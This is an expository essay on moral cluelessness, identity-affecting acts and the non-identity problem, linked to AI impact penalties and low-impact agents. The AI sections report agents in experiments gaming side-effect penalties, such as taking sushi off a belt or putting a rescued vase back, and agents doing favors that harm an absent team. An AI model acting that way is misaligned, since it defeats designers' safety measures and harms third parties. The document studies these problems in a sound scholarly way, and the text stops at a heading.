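# Consequentialist cluelessness, identity-affecting actions and the measurement of AI impact

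## Judging acts by their consequences and machines by what they change

In moral philosophy, cluelessness means having no idea which of two acts would turn out better, because most of any act's consequences are impossible to foresee. Philosophers disagree about whether people are clueless in this sense, and about how much it matters if they are. A related problem has come up in research on artificial intelligence (AI), where one proposal for keeping a powerful system safe is to penalize it for changing the world. If nearly every act changes the world a great deal, it is hard to see how such a penalty could separate harmless acts from dangerous ones.

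Suppose a driver goes out to buy milk and holds up other cars by a few seconds. Some of the people in those cars will conceive a child later that day, and since a tiny delay can change which sperm fertilizes the egg, different children will exist than if the driver had stayed at home. Those children will grow up, cause accidents, save lives and have children of their own. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) use a similar trip in *The Paralysis Argument*. They concede that probably not every drive to the supermarket changes who is born, but say that each one carries a significant risk of doing so.

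The driver wanted milk and got it, which counts in favor of the trip. But a carton of milk is worth very little next to a human life, and the trip may have replaced some lives with others. A machine told to fetch the milk and otherwise change as little as possible may also alter the planet's future population by making the trip. If that counts as a change, its instructions seem to rule out the trip.

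### Better in fact and better in expectation

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* sets out the classic version, in which an act is right if and only if it produces a greater balance of good over bad than anything else the agent could have done. Consequences also matter to people who reject this view because, as Hilary Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* (2016), any plausible moral theory gives their goodness some weight, even if it gives weight to promises and rights as well.

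Traditional consequentialists count as a consequence everything for which the act was a causally necessary condition, however distant in time. The children who exist because of the trip are therefore among its consequences, and so is whatever they go on to do. A narrower view could borrow from the law. Suppose someone gives a friend a set of steak knives, the pattern on the handles reminds her of something terrible her husband did, and she stabs him. The law would treat her act, not the gift, as the cause of his death. A consequentialist could likewise stop counting wherever another person's free choice or a coincidence intervenes, which would exclude nearly everything the later children do from the consequences of the driver's trip. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry mentions this option as worth considering but reports no known attempt to develop it, and the option departs a long way from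 the tradition.

If all consequences count, acts can be compared by their actual consequences or by those the agent had reason to expect. Greaves calls one act *objectively* better than another when its actual consequences are better, regardless of what anyone knew at the time. Suppose Alice buys a bus ticket home for a runaway teenager, who dies when the bus crashes. Some consequentialists accept that Alice acted wrongly but blamelessly, since she could not have foreseen the crash. Others find this verdict absurd and prefer to judge the act by what she had reason to expect.

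That second standard needs two more terms. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability: someone who is exactly as confident that a coin will land heads as that it will land tails has a credence of 0.5 in heads. The expected value of an act is what you get by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by the agent's credence that the act will lead to it, and adding up the results:

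$$EV(A) = \sum_{O} p(O \mid A) \cdot V(O)$$

One act is *subjectively* better than another when its expected value is higher.

The two standards can disagree sharply, as a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson shows. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint and three drugs to choose from. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* assigns values of 100 to a cure, 90 to partial relief and −100 to death. If Jill's credence that B is the cure is 0.5, then B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0. Drug A has an expected value of 90, so it is subjectively the best choice.

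Yet Jill can be certain that A is not objectively the best choice, because whichever of B and C is the cure would do better. A sensible choice has to consider how good or bad the outcomes are as well as how probable they are. If Jill only considered which drug was most likely to be objectively best, she would have to pick between B and C at random, with a 50% chance of killing the patient.

A common objection to consequentialism is that nobody could add up all the effects of driving to the shop. Most consequentialists reply that the total value of an act's consequences is the standard that makes it right, and they leave open how people should make everyday decisions. Similarly, the laws of physics govern the flight of a golf ball, but golfers don't solve equations before they swing. This reply answers the worry about calculation, but a golfer can see where the ball lands and adjust. The driver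 never finds out how the trip affected the next thousand years, so the standard may be correct and still leave the driver with no idea whether the trip met it.

### Why designers wanted to penalize change

In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, a program (the "agent") receives a numerical reward for its actions and learns to act in ways that earn more of it. The designer has to specify what earns reward, and leaving something out can cause problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) imagines a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, since its reward doesn't depend on the vase.

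Penalizing the robot for breaking the vase would not stop it from shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls, and no designer can list every such accident in advance. The problem gets worse as systems become more powerful. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) points out that a sufficiently powerful AI could satisfy the goal "filter spam" by shutting down the internet, and that killing a patient is, strictly speaking, one way to destroy every cancer cell in her body. Each safety clause added to such a goal seems to require another. The paper proposes leaving out these clauses and instead giving the system a general reason to change little.

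An impact penalty is such a reason in numerical form. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general formula that covers most of the proposals, and it comes to this:

$$\text{total reward} = \text{task reward} - \lambda \cdot d(\text{resulting world}, \text{baseline world})$$

Here *d* measures how far apart two states of the world are. The designer measures the agent's effects against the baseline, which is often what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The weight λ is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of change.

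With a suitable weight on the penalty, a robot crossing a room will walk round a vase even though nobody has told it anything about vases. The weight must also be low enough for the robot to do useful work. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) pairs the vase with an omelette, which nobody can make without breaking eggs. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot loses 1 point of reward by walking round the vase, that a one-egg omelette earns it 50, and that a broken vase and a broken egg each count as a change of size 10. Any weight between 0.1 and 5 then gives the right behavior in both cases, because the penalty for breaking the vase is larger than the reward lost on the detour, and the penalty for breaking the egg is smaller than the reward for the omelette. Below 0.1 the robot breaks the vase, and above 5 it doesn't make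 the omelette.

Amodei and colleagues treat change itself as something to avoid because people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to suit themselves, so a random disturbance is more likely to make things worse than better. Distance from the baseline is a substitute for a list of human wishes, which nobody knows how to write. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, described the approach on the podcast AXRP (2021) as a minimal form of value alignment, in which a low-impact agent might not do exactly what people want but could at least avoid turning everything into paperclips.

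The effect of an impact penalty depends heavily on the baseline used to measure change. The obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer while the agent has a task elsewhere in the room. An eaten dish counts as a change from the starting state, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the sushi off the belt before the customer gets it, even though the penalty was meant to stop the agent from interfering.

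Comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent does nothing removes that motive, because the customer eats the sushi in that world too. But suppose a vase on the belt is about to fall, and the agent is rewarded for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the world without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent scores highest by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues therefore preferred to compare, at every step, with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step alone. This worked in their simulations, but it also removes the agent's incentive to clean up after itself. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop, letting in wind that will knock over a vase. The agent incurs the whole penalty for the vase when it opens the door, and gets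 nothing back for closing it.

Doing nothing is harmless for a cleaning robot, which just stands still, but a system driving a car on a highway would crash. In a simulated grid, the designer can define an action that has no effect, but Krakovna acknowledged on AXRP that no such action is well defined in the real world.

### With the act and without it

The philosopher asking about the milk trip and the engineer asking about the machine both compare two histories, one in which the act happens and one in which it does not. To decide whether one act is better than another, it is enough to know the difference in value between the histories, and some consequentialists say explicitly that they are comparing whole worlds. Armstrong and Levinstein set up their penalty in nearly the same way. Their baseline is the world in which nobody ever succeeds in turning the AI on, and an AI has low impact,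 informally, if the world with it is not too different from the baseline.

Both comparisons also have to extend far into the future. Greaves counts effects throughout all time. A penalty that looked only at the next moment would miss delayed effects. An agent could set a vase on a conveyor belt without penalty, since the vase would still be whole when the comparison was made. Krakovna and colleagues therefore project both histories forward without an end point, but with a discount factor that gives later steps less and less weight. Discounting makes distant effects less of a problem for a penalty, but most consequentialists would not allow themselves to use it, since they do not usually think a death matters less because it happens later.

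What the two comparisons do with the difference, once they have it, is not the same:

$$V(\text{with}) - V(\text{without}) \qquad \text{against} \qquad d(\text{with}, \text{without})$$

The quantity on the left can be positive, negative or zero, but the one on the right cannot fall below zero. If the milk trip leads to one change worth +3 and another worth −3, the two cancel out in the first quantity. A measure of distance includes both changes, and generally one does not offset the other. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues favor, is based on how much harder each possible state of the world has become to reach than it would be from the baseline. It is the average of these losses and leaves out any gains. Attainable utility, a rival measure, is based on how well the agent could now pursue a range of different goals. It includes both gains and losses but treats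 both as change, so a gain in one place does not make up for a loss in another under either measure.

The designers did this because a measure with a sign has to separate good changes from bad ones, which takes the knowledge of human wishes that the penalty was supposed to do without. They probably cannot do without it entirely. Lindner and colleagues argue that side effects can be neutral or even welcome, and that a penalty that doesn't account for this will perform badly. Krakovna told AXRP that an impact measure that is both useful and wholly independent of human values is probably impossible. In an example Krakovna credits to Armstrong, a robot tips a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Measuring the physical change will not settle whether this matters, because that depends on whether it was ordinary water or something the owner cared about.

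Some more recent work again considers whether a change is good or bad. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes teams of AI agents, built on language models, that do favors for one another, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. The experimenters penalized only the favors that harmed the absent team. Among favors set up as traps, the rate of harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, while the share of favors that the agents granted fell from 77.5% to 70.5%, so the agents became safer partly by helping less. This kind of penalty requires knowing which favors do harm, and nobody can yet tell whether a trip for milk does harm by changing which children will exist.

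## How ordinary acts change who is born

Greaves illustrates how far the effects of a small kindness can reach with the example of someone who helps an old lady across the road on the way home from work. For the rest of the day, both people get everywhere at slightly different times than they otherwise would have. They delay some people by a few seconds and get out of the way of others, and those people do the same to others in turn. Some strangers meet who would have missed each other. Some of the people affected will, like those delayed by the trip for milk, conceive a child at a slightly different moment.

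A typical ejaculation contains about 200 million sperm, and MacAskill and Mogensen think that a difference of a few milliseconds is likely to change which one fertilizes the egg. A different sperm produces a different child, who gets the same genes from the mother but a different set from the father, and who about half the time is of the other sex. Helping the old lady is then one of the causes of every difference between this child's life and the life the other child would have led.

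### When a different sperm makes a different person

Calling the second child a different person requires an assumption about identity. In *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, Shiller assumes that nobody could have had different parents or different DNA. Shiller adds that no two people share both, which isn't true of identical twins, but the argument needs only the first assumption. MacAskill and Mogensen credit the underlying idea to "The Non-Identity Problem", chapter 16 of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit's own claim was more cautious than the way others have used it.

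Parfit claimed that if a person had not been conceived within a month of the actual date, that person would never have existed. After a month, the egg would be different as well as the sperm. He agreed that a child conceived even a few seconds earlier or later would almost certainly come from a different sperm, but he did not rely on the view that this child would be someone else, because he wanted a premise that nobody would dispute.

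The longer interval lets people with different theories of identity agree. On what Parfit calls the Origin View, each person could only have grown from the particular pair of cells that he or she did grow from. Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* describes a rival view on which a person could have had different parents. On this view, if Plato's parents had been childless, and another Greek couple had had a son who wrote *The Republic*, that son would have been Plato. People who hold the rival view still accept that no other couple would in fact have had such a son.

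If the Origin View is right, a delay of a few seconds changes who is born. Parfit's undisputed claim doesn't establish this by itself, but even if the Origin View is wrong, the delay will change who is born a little later. A baby with a different temperament sleeps differently, and the parents may try for their next child in a different month. Couples will also form who would never otherwise have met, and their children will be people who would not otherwise have existed, even by Parfit's stricter test.

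### How many people an act has to delay

Most people who get held up on a given day are not about to conceive a child. A life of 82 years has about 30,000 days. If each person has two children, roughly the number that keeps a population steady, then two of those 30,000 days include a conception, or one person-day in 15,000. If an act delays *N* people picked more or less at random, the chance that at least one of them conceives a child that day is

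$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{15{,}000}\right)^{N}$$

Among 1,000 people, the chance that at least one was going to conceive a child that day is about 6%, and among 10,000 it is about 49%. Someone who helps an old lady across a quiet street probably changes no conception that day, but a driver in a city at rush hour easily might. Larger disturbances almost certainly do. Parfit says the British miners' strike of 1974 shifted thousands of conceptions by making television close down an hour early. If 15 million people went to bed at a different time, about 1,000 of them, or 500 couples, would otherwise have conceived that night, so the total would reach the thousands in less than a week.

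Published versions of this calculation differ by a factor of nearly a hundred. Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*, a page accompanying a podcast interview, start from the same 30,000 days and two children. They conclude that someone who has affected 7,500 days has "probably" influenced a conception. That doesn't follow, because the chance is only about 39%. Even odds take about 10,400 days, and an average of one conception takes 15,000. Affecting 7,500 days would give an average of one if everybody had four children.

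In the interview, MacAskill says that a life lasts 70,000 days and includes about one child, so 70,000 affected days are enough to change who is born. The inference is reasonable, but 70,000 days is more than 190 years. In a footnote to their 2019 paper, MacAskill and Mogensen also assume one child per person but give the figure as 700,000 days, which would make a lifetime about 1,900 years long. Eighty years is about 700,000 hours, so they most likely wrote "days" by mistake.

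A delay to either parent is enough to change a conception, so each person has two conceptions that a delay could disturb. Counting one child per person divides each child between two parents. Even with a realistic lifespan, that count gives 30,000 person-days per conception, which is twice too many.

The calculation covers only a single day, which makes these corrections less important. MacAskill and Mogensen point out that a slight change to someone's day will plausibly change the days after it too. If a delay leaves 1,000 people's schedules slightly off for fifteen days, it affects 15,000 person-days, and the chance of changing a conception rises from 6% to 63%. If the disturbance never dies out, it will change the identity of every child those people have yet to conceive.

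When an ordinary act disturbs the timing of people's days, some of the disturbance seems more likely than not to last. It could die out, because alarm clocks and train timetables put people back on schedule. But they do so only to within a minute or so, and a few milliseconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg.

### Direct and indirect effects on who exists

Murdering someone who would have had children changes who exists, and so does introducing two people who go on to have a family. Shiller calls such acts directly identity-affecting. An act is indirectly identity-affecting if it brings about one of these. In Shiller's example, someone's choice of cereal changes what a roommate eats for breakfast, which changes the roommate's dinner plans, which changes when some friends have sex.

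The distinction between direct and indirect identity-affecting actions isn't sharp. Shiller counts matchmaking as direct but setting friends up on a blind date as just barely indirect. The two kinds differ mostly in how confident anyone can be about their effects. Killing a future parent is sure to change who is born, while buying one cereal instead of another may do so, depending on how many people it delays.

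The best-known example in this literature comes from the philosopher James Lenman's paper *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). Lenman imagines a bandit named Richard who raids a village in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC. Richard kills everyone except a pregnant woman named Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so if Richard had killed her, Hitler would never have been born.

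Angie is not unusual in being an ancestor of Hitler. The number of places in a family tree doubles with each generation back, and Shiller reckons that by Angie's generation Hitler's tree has something like 2<sup>100</sup> places. That is vastly more than the number of people then alive, so the same people must fill many places each. Shiller concludes that most people of that time who had any descendants in the twentieth century were ancestors of Hitler. Richard could have spared almost anyone in the village with the same result. Many other people also descend from Angie, and they owe their existence to Richard's whim as much as Hitler does.

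### How the changes multiply

The number of changed people grows with each generation. If one person exists who otherwise would not have, and people have two children each, there are two changed people in the next generation, four in the one after that, then eight and sixteen. Growth through descent alone is fairly slow. It takes 33 doublings to get from one person to eight billion, or about a thousand years if a generation lasts 30 years.

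Wiblin and Harris give a much shorter time, saying that a single trip to the cinema replaces practically the whole world population within a century or two. For that to be right, most of the growth has to come from the new people delaying strangers. Suppose a new person slightly delays 100 strangers a day between the ages of 20 and 70. That affects about 1.8 million person-days and changes about 120 conceptions, compared with two new people by descent. If each of those 120 people does the same, the total passes eight billion in five generations, or about 150 years. With only ten strangers a day, it takes closer to three centuries. Remote places would take longer because people don't mix evenly across the planet, but a century or two is at least the right order of magnitude.

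Parfit reached a similar conclusion about large social choices, such as a community's choice between two economic policies. The choice affects whom people marry and when they conceive, and he thought it plausible that after one or two centuries nobody living there would have been born under the other policy. He asked how many of his readers could truly say that they would have been born even if railways and motor cars had never been invented.

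### The non-identity problem

Parfit used these facts to raise a different puzzle from cluelessness, which he called the non-identity problem. A 14-year-old girl decides to have a child, and because she is so young she gives the child a bad start in life. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. Her decision wasn't worse for the child she did have, though it may seem so, because that child has a life worth living and would never have existed if she had waited. It is therefore hard to say whom her decision wronged.

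Large-scale policies also change who is born. If a community uses up its resources and leaves its descendants much poorer, those descendants would not have existed under a more careful policy, so the policy has not made them worse off. Parfit thought the policy was still open to objection. He proposed that, if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the outcome in which people have a lower quality of life is worse.

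In both of these cases the agent can foresee the harm, and the difficulty is to explain what is wrong with causing it. For someone who drives to the shop, it is clear why a happier child would be better than a less happy one, but the driver can't tell which of the two the trip will produce. Parfit's principle implies that the girl should wait, but it gives the driver no guidance, so solving the non-identity problem would leave the driver just as clueless.

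The non-identity problem affects whom the trip can harm. Some philosophers hold that an act harms a person only if that person would have been better off without it. On that view, the trip can't harm people who owe their existence to it, as long as their lives are worth living, and eventually that may be everyone. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that the new people will injure and rescue others who would have existed anyway. They expect it to take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone the trip affects owes their existence to it. In the interview, MacAskill supposes a faster change, with basically everybody being a different person in a hundred years' time. Even on that estimate, the trip could still harm people over several decades who would have existed without it.

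### What identity adds

Greaves remarks in passing that the same points could be made without appealing to identity. Even if the child from the second sperm were the same person as the child from the first, only with different genes, the child would still behave differently, and the effects would still spread. Effects also spread through people who are already alive. For example, a driver who reaches a crossing three seconds later may hit a pedestrian who would otherwise have got across.

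Changing who is conceived is a reliable way for tiny acts to have large effects. A delay of a few milliseconds can lead to a whole human life that would not otherwise have existed. Without this mechanism, one might have to appeal to chaos theory, the study of systems in which small initial differences can lead to large later ones. MacAskill and Mogensen call chaos theory a red herring here, partly because chaotic systems often keep to the same broad pattern however anyone disturbs them.

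Changing who exists may not change history much. Shiller treats the claim that different people make for a different society as a separate premise, since a new population might behave much as the old one would have. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, a handout for an ethics course, raises a similar doubt about the story of Richard and Angie, suggesting that perhaps the Holocaust didn't depend on Hitler's birth. But by the reasoning above, if Angie had died, nearly everyone in twentieth-century Europe would have been somebody else. We would therefore need to know whether a Europe full of other people would have gone through something as terrible, not just whether another politician would have taken Hitler's place, and we can't work that out from genealogy.

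Parfit knew that very many choices change who is born. He wrote that these effects "can be morally ignored" because nobody can predict them in particular, and that people can treat most of their choices as if the same people would exist either way. He did so himself in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, where he assumes that the same people would be born over the next two centuries whether or not a lazy technician checks a tank of nuclear waste, although checking it would presumably change when the technician got home. Lenman argued that consequentialists are not entitled to ignore these effects.

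## The argument that we cannot know which act is better

Lenman's objection to consequentialism starts from the fact that small changes in timing alter who is born, and that the alterations multiply. The MIT handout breaks his argument into steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Acts that change who exists, and acts that lead to such changes, normally have enormous effects that nobody can trace.
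2. Many of the most morally important acts are of this sort, and so are a very large number of trivial ones.
3. The foreseeable effects of all these acts are therefore a drop in the ocean of their actual effects.
4. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
5. So if consequentialism is true, people can hardly ever know whether they are acting rightly.

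Lenman then applies the conclusion to Hitler. Starting the Holocaust vastly changed who was later born, so a consequentialist can't know that Hitler acted wrongly in starting it. But everyone knows that he did, so consequentialism must be false.

Lenman also argues that an adequate moral theory has to help people decide what to do, and that a theory can't do this if nearly all the reasons it recognizes are unknown to them. A consequentialist might answer that people should use a simpler method, such as considering only the foreseeable effects. Lenman replies that a consequentialist can justify a method only by its results. Adopting a method also changes who is born, so people are as ignorant about which method to adopt as they are about which act to choose.

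These are separate objections. Someone who thinks a true moral theory could be useless in practice can dismiss the objection about guidance, but still has to say whether we know that Hitler acted wrongly.

Both objections depend on the claim that people can't tell which act is better. That claim doesn't follow just because the foreseeable effects are a small part of the whole. The unforeseeable effects would also have to be capable of changing which act is better. Greaves points out that everyday judgments about consequences rely on an assumption of non-reversal, which says that adding the ripples (the unforeseeable long-run effects) would not reverse the verdict that the foreseeable effects support. If that assumption were true, a driver could know that the trip for milk was for the best while knowing almost nothing about what it would lead to. Philosophers have defended the assumption by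 arguing that the ripples die away or that they cancel out.

### Ripples on a pond

G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 that the effects of an act get less important with time, because later events depend more and more on circumstances that would have been the same whatever the agent did. An act's immediate effects are prominent changes in a small area, while its later ones are "trifling modifications spread over a very wide area". Most things that are very good or very bad are of the prominent kind, so Moore thought the late effects of two acts might differ too little in value to outweigh an obvious difference in the early ones. For the most part, he claimed only that somebody had to defend this assumption if judgments of right and wrong were to be even probable. J. J. C. Smart was more confident in 1973, writing that remote consequences "rapidly approximate to zero like the furthermost ripples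 on a pond".

Moore needs the total change to shrink, and the pattern he describes doesn't ensure that, even if he describes it correctly. Trifling changes over a very wide area can add up to as much as one prominent change in a narrow one.

Greaves replies that an act's total effect grows over time. If helping an old lady across the road changes which child a couple conceives, many of the resulting differences matter more than the help did, and each generation adds more people who would not otherwise have existed.

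The pond is also a poor comparison for a physical reason. A ripple weakens because the stone supplied a fixed amount of energy, which spreads over a growing circle. The effects of a person who exists because of a three-second delay don't depend on the energy of the delay, since that person eats, works, drives and has children, and can do as much good or harm as anybody else. So people are among Moore's prominent things, and an act that changes who exists keeps producing prominent effects long after the agent is dead.

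### Whether the good and bad effects cancel out

Suppose the later effects are large and numerous. Even if about half are good and half bad, they may not add up to nearly nothing. If they did, the foreseeable benefit would still determine which act was better.

Greaves answers with the theory of random walks. Imagine someone who tosses a fair coin again and again, stepping forward for heads and back for tails. After many tosses this person has taken roughly equal numbers of steps each way, but is unlikely to be standing at the starting point. Let each later effect of an act be worth +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others, and let *S* be the sum of *n* such effects. MathWorld's *1-Dimensional Random Walk* gives the average distance from zero, for large *n*, as

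$$E|S| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}$$

If an act has a foreseen benefit of 1 and 10,000 later effects, each of size 1, the formula gives a typical net later effect of about 80 times the foreseen benefit. That net effect is as likely to be bad as good.

The act is objectively better than its alternative if 1 + *S* is greater than zero. An even number of steps of +1 or −1 always adds up to an even number, so this happens whenever *S* is zero or more. Positive and negative totals are equally likely, which means that the foreseen benefit only makes a difference when the later effects cancel exactly. The chance of that is about

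$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{10{,}000\,\pi}} \approx 0.8\%$$

Without the foreseen benefit, the act would be better in half of the remaining cases and the two acts would tie in this 0.8%. With it, the act wins the ties as well, so its chance of being objectively better is 49.6% + 0.8% = 50.4%. The more later effects there are, the less the benefit helps:

| Later effects of size 1 | Typical net ripple | Chance that the act is objectively better |
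|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 54% |
| 10,000 | 80 | 50.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 800 | 50.04% |
| 100,000,000 | 8,000 | 50.004% |

As the number of effects grows, the amount left after the good and bad cancel increases, even though it becomes a smaller proportion of the total. With 10,000 effects, a net effect of 80 means that more than 99% of the good and bad has canceled. People who expect the effects to cancel are therefore right about the proportions, but the foreseen benefit must be weighed against the amount left over.

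Some of the coin-tossing model's simplifications make the ripples look smaller than they probably are. One person's actions are not independent of each other. If the 10,000 effects came from 100 people, and each person's effects all pushed in the same direction, the typical net ripple would be about 800 instead of 80. Effects also differ in size, and a single effect of size 100 adds as much uncertainty to the total as 10,000 effects of size 1. The ripples would cancel almost completely only if later effects systematically undid earlier ones, and chance alone doesn't cause that.

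The model is very sensitive to the assumption that good and bad effects are equally likely. If each of the 10,000 effects had a 51% chance of being good, they would add up to +200 on average, and the act would have about a 98% chance of being better. So the figure of 50.4% only applies to someone who has no idea whether these effects are more likely to be good or bad.

The economist Tyler Cowen thought in 2006 that cancellation was a good enough reply for "big" acts at least. Greaves disagrees, but a simple calculation supports Cowen more than one might expect. If an act eventually replaces all eight billion people on Earth, and each replacement makes the world better or worse by the value of one life, at random, the typical net effect of the replacements is about 71,000 lives. That is far larger than the benefit of saving one person but far smaller than the harm of killing six million, even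 though six million is less than a tenth of one percent of eight billion. On these assumptions, the typical net effect would take about 7,000 generations of eight billion people, or some 200,000 years, to reach six million lives.

This is a problem for Lenman's Hitler example, because foreseeable effects can be a tiny part of an act's total effects and still decide which act is better. His conclusion requires the later effects to be concentrated in large events. They very likely are, since wars, epidemics and tyrannies kill people by the million. If a world with a different population has one more war that kills 50 million people, or one fewer, that alone outweighs six million deaths. Over several centuries such a difference seems more likely than not. Greaves is therefore probably right even about very big acts, but more because single disasters can kill so many people than because of the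 square root of *n*.

Greaves concludes that in roughly half of all cases, the act that looks better from its foreseeable effects would turn out worse once unforeseeable effects were counted. On this view, nobody is ever justified in being much more than 50% confident that one act is objectively better than another.

### Accepting the ignorance

Many consequentialists respond by comparing expected values instead, hoping that the long-run effects don't change them. Another response, which doesn't rely on expected values, is to accept that people rarely or never know which act has the better consequences but deny that this counts against consequentialism.

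The philosopher Richard Chappell rejects the demand for guidance. He thinks that what makes an act right need not also be a method for choosing acts. Suppose you have to push a lever left or right, and you know that one of the two positions will save the world but have no way to find out which. The fate of the world still matters enormously, and it would be bizarre to infer otherwise from the fact that you are in a bad position to do anything about it. Chappell thinks we have to settle what matters before we ask whether we can track it, and that there is no guarantee that we can.

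This seems correct as far as it goes. Wanting a usable theory is not evidence that an unusable one is false. But the person at the lever still has to choose which way to push it, and Lenman's point about methods still stands. If actual results are the only standard, a consequentialist has no evident reason to follow the foreseeable effects instead of flipping a coin. The MIT handout suggests avoiding this problem by making expected consequences the standard of rightness. That changes the theory instead of defending it, because rightness would no longer depend on actual consequences.

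Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action will tend to have better consequences, and that this is a good reason to recommend strategies based on them. The coin-tossing model illustrates how this could work. Suppose someone performs 10,000 helpful acts, each with a foreseen benefit of 1 and 10,000 random effects of its own. The benefits add up to 10,000, while the typical net ripple grows only to about 8,000. The whole series then has about an 84% chance of doing more good than harm, and a series of 40,000 such acts has about a 98% chance.

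So a policy can be a good bet even though each act under it has only a slightly better than even chance of being right. This holds only if good and bad knock-on effects are equally likely, which Lenman says consequentialists have no right to assume. The calculation also treats the knock-on effects of each act as independent, although they all affect the same population. Nor does it help someone who wants to know whether today's act was right, since the chance that it was is still 50.4%.

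Another reply, from Dorsey (2012) in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, is that Lenman's argument should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism troubles metaphysical realists, who believe that the world is the way it is regardless of what anyone thinks. If realism is true, all our experiences could in principle be misleading, and a sceptic will conclude that we know nothing about the world. Most realists keep their view anyway, because they think there are facts about the world whether or not the sceptic is right. Similarly, there could be a fact about which act is better even if nobody can discover it. Dorsey thinks that anyone who rejects consequentialism because of cluelessness is in an awkward position, since the same reasoning seems to count against realism.

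The comparison shows that a theory can be true even if it makes certain facts undiscoverable, but it is less reassuring about what we know. Most realists think they do know that they have hands, and that the sceptic has made a mistake somewhere. A consequentialist can't so easily claim to know that the trip for milk was for the best, because the case for cluelessness rests on ordinary facts about conception that almost nobody disputes, whereas the sceptic gives us no positive reason to think that we are dreaming. Consequentialists who accept the ignorance hold a consistent position, but they concede a great deal, like realists who accept the sceptic's conclusion and remain realists.

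It may give up the evidence for consequentialism. Silva's *Debunking Objective Consequentialism* starts from the commonsense view that we know, or at least justifiably believe, some things about which of our possible acts are right. People use these beliefs to work out which moral theory is correct. If consequentialism implies that nearly all such beliefs are unjustified, its supporters can no longer cite them in its favor. They would need other support, such as a direct argument that only consequences can matter.

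Joe Slater's *A Bit Less Clueless* (2026) might fill part of this gap. Slater considers simply accepting widespread ignorance, but he also points to "closed scenarios", cases whose description rules out massive ramification. For example, two people are the last living things in the universe, both will certainly die within the hour, and one can give the other a painkiller. Nobody else will ever exist, so nothing the painkiller leads to can outweigh the relief. If such cases are possible, consequentialists can say which act is better in them and check those verdicts against what people find plausible, as they would for any other moral theory.

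Closed scenarios also help explain why people are so confident about cruelty. Torturing the other person for that last hour would clearly be worse than leaving them alone, on consequentialist grounds and most others. But Hitler did not act in a closed scenario, and neither does anyone else, so the consequentialist verdict on actual cruelty remains as uncertain as before. Slater doesn't expect many people to be satisfied with either response, and suggests that we may learn something from their dissatisfaction about what we demand from a moral theory. Perhaps people want to know which of their own acts are right, and a theory that settles this only for imaginary cases will seem inadequate to them even if it is true.

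### Other moral theories

Greaves notes that Lenman and many others write as if cluelessness were a problem only for consequentialists. Smart and the philosophers Shelly Kagan and Elinor Mason introduced it as a problem for consequentialism, then observed that it affects a much wider class of theories. Someone who believes in promises and rights will often face choices that involve neither, such as which of two hospitals to fund. If the only remaining reason to prefer one hospital is that funding it will do more good, that person is just as clueless as a consequentialist.

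Lenman avoids this by holding that non-consequentialists should ordinarily treat the invisible effects of their acts as no moral concern of theirs. He agrees that those effects matter, but thinks they matter the way earthquakes do. Hitler's crimes were terrible, yet we can't sensibly hold them against someone who saved the life of one of his distant ancestors. Lenman is surely right about blame, but his view is harder to accept as a claim about what people should care about, because a decent person cares about earthquakes and would try to prevent one if they could. Someone at Chappell's lever who was indifferent because they couldn't foresee the outcome would be missing something, whatever moral theory they held.

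## Whether chance makes the effects of an act fade

Lenman's argument compares the future that follows if Richard spares Angie with the one that follows if he kills her. Lenman noticed that each act might instead lead to endlessly branching futures, each branch with its own probability, but he set this aside because he thought it would make matters even worse for consequentialists. Shiller took it up in 2021 and reached a more comforting conclusion. If chance events are common, an act closes off some possible futures and leaves others open, and the ones left open may look much the same overall whichever act the agent chooses.

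An event is a matter of chance in this sense only if the laws of nature and everything that has happened so far allow more than one outcome. A coin toss doesn't qualify if the force of the thumb determines how the coin will land, even if nobody can measure that force. Nobody knows whether such chance events exist, but Shiller finds the possibility plausible enough to take seriously.

An event can have many causes and still depend on every one of them, so mixing with other causes, which Moore thought made the effects of an act fade, isn't enough by itself. Fair shuffling does make a card's starting position irrelevant. If someone puts the three of diamonds on top of a deck and then shuffles fairly, the top card is no more likely to be the three of diamonds than any other card. If the generations between Richard and the twentieth century shuffled history in this way, sparing Angie raised the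 chance that Hitler himself would exist, since he had to descend from her, but perhaps not the chance that someone just like him would.

### Measuring the difference between two sets of futures

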